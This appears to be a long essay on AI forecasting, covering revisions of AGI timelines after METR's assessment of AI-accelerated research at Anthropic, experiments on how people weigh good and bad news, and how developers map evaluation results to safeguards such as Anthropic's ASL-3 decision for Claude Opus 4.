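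The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion, and growth of two to three times a year from there would have given a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The same forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected about 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

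The AI Digest group correctly expected a FrontierMath score of about 40% by the end of 2025. More than half a year later, Todd expected a lower score for the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected an even lower one. The later forecasters did worse despite having more evidence, so who was in a group probably mattered more than how much evidence they had.

Within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are far off, because they doubt that the scores are good evidence of AI's ability to replace human workers.

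### Why timelines lengthened in 2025

Timelines moved in both directions over this period. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes a wave of excitement after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o3's benchmark results in December 2024 were far better than people had expected, although Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's release was slower and less impressive than the preview had suggested. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

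Later in the year, forecasters began to expect AGI later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, its expected arrival moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. Wiblin gives several reasons for the change. Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, had not made models much better at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to multiply thinking time by the same factor again. Wiblin was not very confident in this explanation, because AI companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

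At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to 15% and 45% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

He did this in a year of unusually fast progress. METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. But he had thought even faster progress was plausible, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and got very large training runs to work. A forecaster who had expected the old pace to continue should have shortened their timelines on the same data.

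Going from 25% to 15% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, so Greenblatt treated the year's evidence as nearly twice as likely if full automation was not coming by 2029 as if it was. His implied probability that full automation would arrive in the four years after 2029, given that it had not arrived by then, rose only from 33% to 35%. With the two revisions, he lowered the probability of the fastest scenarios and left the rest of his forecast almost unchanged, which fits evidence against a sudden leap and in favour of steady progress.

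One reader asked whether Greenblatt was putting too much weight on a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. One revision is not enough for Augenblick and Rabin's test to settle this. When Greenblatt went from 25% to 15%, his movement (the squared change in probability) was only 0.01, while his uncertainty (the probability times one minus the probability) fell by 0.06. The revision would count towards overreaction only if he later went back up.

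Greenblatt's forecast of the pace now looks too slow. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, according to press coverage. Greenblatt had calculated that AI would need 96-day doublings to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and had called this fairly unlikely, at roughly 25%. Progress has been closer to the 96-day pace than to the 170-day pace he expected, though METR's newer tasks make the comparison inexact.

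Opinion had turned again by the time Wiblin published *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). He recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

Beliefs inferred from option prices moved too much when the outcome was months away and too little when it was close. AI forecasts show a loosely similar pattern. Forecasts of next year's scores were often too low, while predicted AGI dates swung back and forth by years. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people forecast the scores and the AGI dates.

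### The AI Futures Project returns to 2027

The forecasters with the best-known reversal belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. These were their main dated forecasts:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding: median of 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2030s for Eli Lifland |
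| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | All the authors: a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

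The forecasters' median was never 2027, so it did not move from 2027 to 2029 or later and back again, as the table might suggest. Todd describes the original scenario as their single most likely path, which came earlier than their median. Wiblin says that even when they published the scenario, they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than it depicted.

The forecasts also concern different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than a system that can automate coding, so Kokotajlo's August forecast already implied shorter timelines than his February one. Part of the earlier lengthening came from fixing the forecasters' model, not from test results. According to Wiblin, they had not accounted for AI research getting harder as it advances, and doing so pushed their dates back by one to two years.

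In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also checked their AI 2027 scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. For example, AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Unlike most groups in Todd's comparison, these forecasters had mostly overestimated progress, so lengthening their timelines was a reasonable response.

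Augenblick and Rabin's test cannot show whether the November change went too far. The test compares a forecast's movement with the fall in its uncertainty, and these are always equal after one revision from exactly 50%, where Kokotajlo started in August. The project posts dated probability distributions online, so an outsider could follow one milestone through several revisions, but the data would still come from only a few people answering closely related questions.

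### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the November change. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

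METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the industry-wide figure is less reliable.

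METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic also redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR considered much of the redacted evidence open to more than one interpretation.

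Lifland and colleagues combined the main estimate with the guess about AI's share. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 90% faster, and 80% of that is 72%, which gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. The same arithmetic gives very different answers for METR's other estimates:

| Estimate of the overall speed-up | AI-driven speed-up if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest under other assumptions) | 1.1 |
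| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 |
| 2.9 (highest under other assumptions) | 2.5 |

Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. If the 1.7 figure is right, it was a surprise of more than 4.6 bits. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. His forecast would be nearly right if the estimate for all developers is the more accurate one.

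### How far one report should move a forecast

If progress has doubled in speed, a large revision is easy to justify. Suppose a forecaster had assumed that progress would continue at the old pace and expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2029, 26 months after the report. At twice that pace, it would take 13 months, until December 2027. The argument is weaker for Kokotajlo, because his August forecast already allowed for some acceleration. But a lasting AI-driven speed-up should grow as models improve.

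METR, which produced the report, took no payment from Anthropic, and its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. People are usually more believable when they report something they did not expect than when they report what they had been predicting. METR did disclose that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work.

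How far a reader should revise her estimate of the AI-driven speed-up depends on how much weight she should give METR's figure of 1.7. Suppose her median was 1.3 and she saw a 4% chance of at least 1.7, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a log scale. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is roughly a 95% interval, and AI's share is exactly 80%, the measurement error is about 0.19 on the same scale. METR's figure then gets a weight of 0.40, and her new estimate should be about 1.45. Her probability that the true speed-up is at least 1.7 should rise from 4% to about 9%.

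The report was also less surprising than the 4% suggests. With these numbers, METR had about a 13% chance of reporting at least 1.7, because a noisy estimate can come out high even when the true value is not.

But this calculation assumes that the reader's earlier forecast was sound, and a surprising result is also evidence that it wasn't. Suppose she saw a 10% chance that her model of AI progress was badly wrong, and a 40% chance of a figure of at least 1.7 if it was. After seeing such a figure, she should raise the 10% to about 25%. A one-in-four chance that her model left something out gives her good reason to revise well beyond 1.45. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusions about which part had failed.

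They then estimated dates assuming the 1.7 was correct. In the model simulations that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028.

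This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on the past year's data from Anthropic. If the company's scores or its employees' reports exaggerate the acceleration, several of the dates will be too early. The February review also found that AI's contribution to research was behind the pace of AI 2027, but by November the forecasters calculated that it was five months ahead. Either AI's contribution grew extremely fast in between, or at least one estimate was far off.

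The public evidence alone seems to justify shortening timelines, but by less than the AI Futures Project did. Readers outside Anthropic and METR cannot judge whether the private evidence justifies the rest of the revision.

### Signs before November

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was not surprised by the report and changed his own views only slightly. He argued that people who needed to make major changes had previously misjudged the situation. On this view, the November revisions were justified, and their size reflects how much the forecasters had underreacted before.

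There had been earlier signs. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good and concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. About six weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July.

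Most of these signs came from Anthropic or depended on its figures, which gave outsiders some reason to discount them. METR's report was valuable partly because it gave outsiders less reason to discount those figures. Mowshowitz wrote his account after the event and included no earlier probability, so readers can't tell how much of his lack of surprise was hindsight.

Before the report came out, Greenblatt had written down what would change his mind. Anthropic had suggested in the spring that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called a true fourfold speed-up of researchers' work very unlikely, but said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe in one. Cotra's calculation from METR's figures puts the necessary speed-up nearer tenfold. Her calculation is hard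 to accept, but anyone who accepts it and shared Greenblatt's view in the spring would be following a plan made in advance if they sharply shortened their timelines.

### A rival explanation for the acceleration

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposed a different cause for Anthropic's faster progress. On the Epoch index, the industry's best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that this acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier, when AI agents were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup.

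nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best models aren't improving at four times the original rate, as they should be by now if AI-assisted research had doubled the pace a second time. The explanation also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because that figure's baseline already includes much of OpenAI's acceleration.

Epoch AI's findings give some support to the idea that reasoning training can have such a large effect. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, and that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

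Like nostalgebraist, METR thought that factors other than AI had helped start the acceleration, but they disagree about why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace continued after 2024 without much help from AI agents, so the fact that Anthropic's has continued is, by itself, weak evidence that AI is responsible. METR may have much better evidence in the redacted material.

The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, and this version still includes a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could defend a jump with no later change of pace, but that the unreleased models on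 METR's graph make that view untenable.

### Results that would separate the two readings

Future scores could help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic is gaining from a late move to reasoning training, its scores should keep rising at roughly the new rate of about 29 points a year on its index, or more slowly. If AI is causing the acceleration, the rate should keep increasing, because each better model speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project models AI's boost to research as growing roughly exponentially until AI can fully automate coding.

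Other companies would provide a cleaner comparison. OpenAI already had its reasoning speed-up in 2024, so a second clear acceleration there would be hard to explain by reasoning again. If OpenAI's researchers used equally capable agents for a year and the company's models kept improving at the same rate, METR's guess about AI's share would look too high. Companies have unreleased models, so outsiders might see either result late.

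METR's update on public models, published later in November, is of limited help. A doubling time of 110 days is about 1.2 times as fast as the pace Greenblatt reported for 2025 and 1.7 times as fast as the pace for 2024. The 1.4 figure for all developers is within that range, and 1.9 is above it. But faster growth in time horizons does not show what caused it, and capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of the update's title.

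Repeating the Anthropic assessment in the spring of 2027 would be more informative, especially with new benchmarks, since Anthropic's existing ones are close to saturation. The forecasters' matching estimates were an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. Another increase of 0.5 would bring it to 2.2 by May 2027, and exponential growth would take it higher. An estimate of 2.2 or more would suggest that the November revision was justified, or even too small. If the estimate were nearer 1.3, forecasters who had moved their forecasts to 2027 mainly because of METR's report should reverse much of that change.

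## Whether good news changes beliefs more than bad news

A person can react too strongly or too weakly to evidence and still treat hopeful and worrying results alike. Asymmetric updating is a separate error, which consists of giving good news more or less weight than equally strong bad news. Economists usually test for it by estimating the c in Grether's regression twice, once for each kind of news:

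after good news: log posterior odds = d × log prior odds + c(good) × log likelihood ratio

after bad news: log posterior odds = d × log prior odds + c(bad) × log likelihood ratio

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, both values of c are 1.

Good and bad news can change beliefs by different amounts because people trust news they want to be true, or because they trust news that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). An optimist's behaviour doesn't show which habit she has, because news she welcomes usually also confirms what she thought. A pessimist's behaviour is more revealing. For example, a safety researcher who expects a model to fail an honesty test would be glad to see it pass, even though that would contradict her prediction.

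### Good news for whom?

People in AI also disagree about which results are good news. Suppose a new model does far better than expected on a hacking test. Its developer may be pleased, because capable models are easier to sell, while a safety researcher may be alarmed. But if she has warned for years that such models were coming, the result also shows she was right and may help her win her next grant.

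Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people favour news that is merely good for the world. More than 1,500 American online workers answered factual questions, such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each gave a median guess, a figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the reliable one.

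Someone who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing about the source from this message. She had said the truth was equally likely to be above or below her guess, so each source was equally likely to send either message. If people consistently trust one kind of message more, they are biased.

Participants rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference well within the margin of error. But they trusted news 5.3 points more when it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more when it told them they had done better in the experiment than they had thought.

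If AI researchers are like the participants in the experiment, the safety researcher will be too ready to believe the alarming hacking result, because her record of warnings will influence her more than her hopes for the world. But those hopes may matter more in AI than they did in the experiment. Most participants probably had little at stake in leukaemia survival rates, whereas some safety researchers think AI could kill them.

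### Feedback about oneself

Much of the evidence that people favour good news comes from studies that tell people about themselves. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people information about their own intelligence and beauty. People revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes after good news, but after bad news their revisions were much less predictable and didn't reflect how strong the news was. This difference didn't appear in a neutral control task. Barron (2021) notes in *Belief updating* that it appeared for beauty but not for intelligence.

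*Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) did find an asymmetry in how people update beliefs about their intelligence. University students took a four-minute IQ test and estimated their chance of having scored in the top half. They then received four signals about whether they had, each 75% likely to be correct, and estimated again after each one. The main analysis covers 656 students and leaves out those who never changed their estimate or who ever moved it in the wrong direction.

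The estimate of c was 0.37 for good news and 0.30 for bad. A student who started at 50% should have moved to 75% after one good signal or to 25% after one bad signal. With these values of c, she would move to 60% or 42%. She reacts a little more to good news, but her underreaction to both kinds is a much bigger error. The asymmetry still raised average confidence by 4.8 percentage points among the 224 students who received two good and two bad signals, which should have canceled out.

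To check whether self-image was responsible, Mobius and colleagues repeated the exercise a month later with a small group of the same students, this time with signals about a robot's performance. The students reacted about twice as strongly as they had to news about themselves. Mobius and colleagues point out that the asymmetry shrank relative to the overall reaction. In absolute terms it hardly changed, since c was about 0.1 higher for good news in both tasks. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that people resist feedback about themselves than that self-image makes them give good news more weight than bad.

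People can also protect a flattering belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. About 9% of the students would have paid to avoid learning whether they were in the top half, and less confident students were more likely to be willing to pay. A developer with doubts about a model could likewise decide not to run a test, and a study of how the developer reacts to test results would miss that decision.

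### Experiments that found no preference for good news

In *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, Coutts (2017) asked 326 New York University students to estimate the chances of four events, including certain dice rolls and having scored in the top 15% on a quiz. They gave a new estimate after each of three signals, and each signal had a two-thirds chance of being correct. For about half of the events, a student stood to win $80 if the event had occurred.

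When students had money or pride at stake, they gave bad news more weight than good, with c at 0.78 for bad news and 0.59 for good. When they had nothing at stake, the values were almost the same, at 0.81 for signals that the event had not occurred and 0.58 for signals that it had. The apparent pessimism therefore had little to do with what the students wanted.

The mix of signals may explain the pattern. Most of the events were unlikely, so 63% of the signals were negative, and students tended to underweight whichever kind they saw less often. Students who saw one positive and two negative signals had a c of 0.43 for the positive one and 0.83 for the negative ones. For those who saw two positive signals and one negative, c was 0.80 for the positive ones and 0.56 for the negative one. In a year when most AI scores beat the forecasts, people might underweight an occasional disappointing result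 simply because such results were rare, and an observer could mistake that for wishful thinking.

Barron avoided the problem by balancing the signals. In London and Berlin, 222 participants watched a computer draw balls from one of two urns and estimated which urn it was using. Some would receive £10 if it was one urn and 10p if it was the other, while the rest would receive 10p either way. Both groups updated their estimates much as Bayes' rule prescribes, with no significant asymmetry between good and bad news. This is mildly reassuring about investors, although a £10 prize is a poor proxy for a stake in an AI company.

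Barron counted three economics papers that found stronger reactions to good news and three that found stronger reactions to bad news. Five more, including Barron's own, found no asymmetry that depended on what people wanted.

Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, suggests that some experiments failed to find a stronger response to good news because their news was too mild. It hurts more to learn that you scored in the bottom tenth than in the bottom half. In her experiment, people took an IQ test and then saw a number from 1 (best) to 10, which was equally likely to be their true rank or random. People who saw a 1, 2 or 3 rated it about ten percentage points more likely to be their true rank than people who saw a worse number did. Another group considered all ten numbers as hypothetical results and showed no such difference.

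In that experiment, people weighed good and bad news equally until the news was real. This is another argument for conditional forecasts, since developers who say before a test what a pass or a failure would mean are less likely to favour the result they hope for.

### The dispute over optimism

Psychologists have reported more consistently than economists that people respond more to good news than to bad. In a well-known 2011 study, Tali Sharot and colleagues examined how people revised their estimates of their chances of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. According to Coutts, people revised their estimates more after good news. In 2016 Shah and colleagues argued that much of this research had methodological flaws. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained when researchers accounted for them.

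One difficulty with experiments that tell people an average risk is that their own risk may differ from the average. Suppose burglars rob 10% of homes each year, and an experimenter tells this to 200 people. Half of them know nothing about their own risk. Fifty of these had guessed 5% and fifty had guessed 15%, and they all change their estimates to 10%. The other hundred know their own risk precisely. Eighty have good locks and a 2% risk, and twenty have bad locks and a 42% risk, so they rightly keep their estimates.

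The experimenter sees that 70 people heard good news, meaning that the average risk was below their own estimate, and that 50 of them changed their minds. Only 50 of the 130 who heard bad news did. The group looks optimistic although nobody in it is biased. Similarly, a developer whose private tests show that its model is safer than most could be right to ignore a worrying report about AI models in general.

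### People who choose development programmes

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people who are much more like AI funders than students are. They ran experiments with about 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers. The rest were split roughly equally between researchers and practitioners, such as staff of the two banks and of aid agencies.

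Participants estimated how much cash transfers and school meals would raise school enrolment from 90%. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, which also showed how certain they were. Policymakers were less familiar with the programmes than researchers, but they expected larger effects and were more certain of them.

They then saw results from two hypothetical studies. Vivalt and Coville randomly chose whether these included an unusually good result, two percentage points above the person's own estimate, or an unusually bad one, two points below it. They also varied whether the results had narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Vivalt writes in *Variance neglect* that the experiment can distinguish a preference for good news from confirmation bias. The good and bad results were equally far from the person's estimate, so neither fitted their existing beliefs better.

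Vivalt and Coville used each person's old and new estimates to calculate the weight that person gave the new evidence, which is w in the formula for benchmark scores. It should lie between 0 and 1, but only 55% of the weights did. The rest came from people who moved their estimates away from the evidence or past it. Good news got 0.17 more weight than bad news among weights between −0.5 and 1.5, a range that allows for some imprecision in the answers. The difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant among weights between 0 and 1.

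In another calculation, the median participant behaved as if each result were 0.23 percentage points better than it was. The figure was 0.52 for policymakers and 0.18 for researchers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Expertise in the programmes also made no detectable difference to the bias. AI funders should probably not assume that technical staff are free of this bias, though the data are noisy enough that a moderate advantage could easily have gone undetected.

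### Reading past the confidence interval

The experiment also tested for variance neglect. A person who follows Bayes' rule gives a result much less weight when its confidence interval is wide. Participants reduced the weight by less than Bayes' rule requires, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

A follow-up with 877 online workers gave clearer evidence. They bid tokens for study results that would help them guess a programme's effect. Given their beliefs, they should have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise, but they bid 22 and 17. Their bids were somewhat better, at 26 and 15, when they saw equivalent sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. They also bid more for a 99% confidence interval than for a 95% interval from the same data, although the two contain the same information.

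The reader who expected 6.5 hours should have given METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 0.28 and moved to 7.7 hours. If the measurement error had been half as large, she should have given it a weight of 0.61 and moved to 9.4 hours. A reader who ignores precision and uses 0.45 in both cases would move to about 8.6 hours, which is too far in the first case and not far enough in the second. If readers of AI evaluations resemble the online workers, it may help to tell them how few long tasks the suite contained, as well as giving the confidence interval.

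Vivalt and Coville simulated how a typical participant would respond to six new studies, whose results they drew at random from a distribution that resembled the real evidence on cash transfers. After seeing the studies, the participant would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while Bayes' rule gives 4.1. She would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Some of the error would remain even after nearly 50 studies.

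In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the studies of cash transfers showed effects one percentage point larger, participants gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. When the confidence intervals were wide, participants gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and research 5.7 points more.

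These professionals did notice confidence intervals when spending money. Vivalt and Coville calculate, very roughly, that the professionals would have cut the share by 14.5 points if they had understood how imprecise the results were. Funders may similarly be cautious about a noisy AI evaluation, but not cautious enough.

### When conviction decides which news counts

Nearly everyone wants more children in school, but people disagree about what they want from AI, so climate change is a closer parallel. In 2017 Cass Sunstein and colleagues gave people news suggesting that the world would warm by more, or by less, than scientists had thought. People who doubted man-made climate change revised their forecasts after the good news but not after the bad, while those who strongly believed in it revised theirs far more after the bad news than after the good. Thaler attributes this asymmetry to people's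 prior beliefs.

The same pattern in AI would mean that worried people react more to alarming results and unworried people to reassuring ones. Mixed evidence would then move their beliefs further apart. Suppose one person gives some AI danger an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. Each sees an alarming result with a likelihood ratio of three and a reassuring result that cancels it. Both should end where they started. If each gives full weight to the result that fits their view and half weight to the other, they will end at 87% and 13%. Many AI announcements contain both kinds of news, as Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview did.

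The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before and after the trial of novices in a laboratory would allow a rough check. The result was reassuring, so if people resist evidence against their convictions, the forecasters who were most worried at first should have lowered their estimates less than the evidence warranted. However, unusually high first estimates tend to fall when people are asked again, even without news, and this could hide the effect.

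### Different trust in the same source

It may be wrong to call any of these people biased, because two people who trust a source to different degrees can both follow Bayes' rule and still react very differently to what it reports.

Suppose a developer's safety test passes 75% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones. An honest developer reports the true result, while a dishonest one always announces a pass. Two readers initially think the model has a 50% chance of being safe, but one is 90% sure the developer is honest and the other is only 20% sure.

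| Developer's announcement | Trusting reader's belief that the model is safe | Distrustful reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 53% |
| Failure | 25% | 25% |

Both readers change their beliefs equally when a developer announces a failure, because only an honest developer would announce one. The distrustful reader shifts her belief by 25 points after bad news but only three after good news. She is updating correctly, even though she looks like a committed pessimist.

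The objection applies to the climate study too. General distrust of scientists would make a person react less to both kinds of news. But someone who thinks scientists exaggerate has a reason to doubt their warnings and believe their reassurances. Strong prior beliefs can also legitimately affect how much someone trusts a result, since a result that contradicts something well established may mean the test is broken.

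Widespread optimism also does not prove that people have misread the evidence. Mobius and colleagues repeat an example in which half of all drivers are safe and only unsafe drivers have accidents. Drivers who have not yet had an accident are a majority, and each of them should think they are more likely to be safe than not. The same could be true of AI developers. If half of all models have a hidden flaw and a test catches half of the flawed ones, 75% of models will pass. Each developer whose model passes should be 67% confident that it has no flaw, so most developers will be more confident than the overall rate of 50% seems to justify.

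Biased beliefs also differ from deliberately cautious rules, such as requiring stronger evidence to remove a safeguard than to add one.

### Testing the readers of AI evaluations

None of these experiments included AI developers or safety researchers, and none showed participants an AI evaluation. Thaler's method would suit a study that did both, because it first asks participants for their median estimate, which makes the good and bad news equally strong.

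The organisers would need a set of unpublished evaluation results. For each evaluation, participants would state which outcome they would welcome and which they had predicted in public, and then give a median forecast. A source known to be right 75% of the time would tell them whether the true result was higher or lower than that forecast. Participants should be 75% sure that the report was right, whichever direction it gave. The organisers should send equal numbers of "higher" and "lower" reports, so that participants don't underweight one kind because it is rare.

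For a capability evaluation, the two motives predict different errors for some people:

| Participant | Trusts more if they favour welcome news | Trusts more if they favour vindication |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who predicted fast progress | "Higher" | "Higher" |
| AI investor who predicted slow progress | "Higher" | "Lower" |
| Safety researcher who warned of fast progress | "Lower" | "Higher" |
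| Safety researcher who predicted slow progress | "Lower" | "Lower" |

The investor and the safety researcher who warned of fast progress are the most useful participants because each has conflicting motives. If a study recruited only enthusiastic developers, researchers could find a large bias but be unable to tell what caused it.

A second round would account for trust by using reports from real sources, such as the developer or METR. Before seeing a report, each participant would estimate how likely a "higher" report from that source is to be right, and do the same for a "lower" report. The two estimates may differ, as they would for the distrustful reader of the safety test. Suppose a participant estimates 60% for a "higher" report from the developer, then 75% once she receives one. Her trust or distrust of the developer cannot explain the change, because her first estimate already took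 it into account.

The study doesn't need to be large. If the answers were about as noisy as those in Thaler's experiment, roughly 800 from each group of interest would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias as big as the political one. That means 80 people per group answering ten questions each, and Parry and colleagues recruited 77 forecasters for a much longer survey.

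## How AI developers turn test results into safety judgements

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which evaluation results require which safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and sets a standard of protection for each (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In 2025 the baseline standard was AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and the next was ASL-3. Under rules like these, protections change in large steps, although a developer's belief about a model can change by any amount.

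### When a small change in belief should change a decision

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a harm that costs L. If the harm has probability p, the safeguard saves p × L on average, so a developer should add it when

p > C / L.

If the harm would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguard (L = 100C), the threshold is 1%, so a rise in the developer's estimate from 0.9% to 1.1% should change the decision.

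The p in this rule is an average of the risk levels the developer considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the risk from a model is 0.2%, but sees a 10% chance that its tests missed something and the risk is 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.18%, so the developer should add the safeguard even though it thinks the risk is probably far below the threshold. If better tests later rule out the higher figure, it can remove the safeguard without contradicting itself.

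A developer that follows this rule will often restrict models that turn out to be harmless. If it acts whenever the risk is 2%, it will have restricted a harmless model 49 times out of 50. The developer accepts this deliberately because wrongly releasing a harmful model would do more damage than wrongly restricting a harmless one, though the pattern can look like asymmetric updating. Bias would change the risk estimate itself. A nervous developer might estimate 2% when the evidence supports 0.2%, and one with a launch date approaching might make the opposite error. Outsiders can distinguish caution from bias only if the developer publishes its probability estimate as well as its decision.

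### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. It had tested the model on proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous work, and Opus 4 did clearly better on some of them than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests, which included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon and a test of whether it could evade DNA order screening. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

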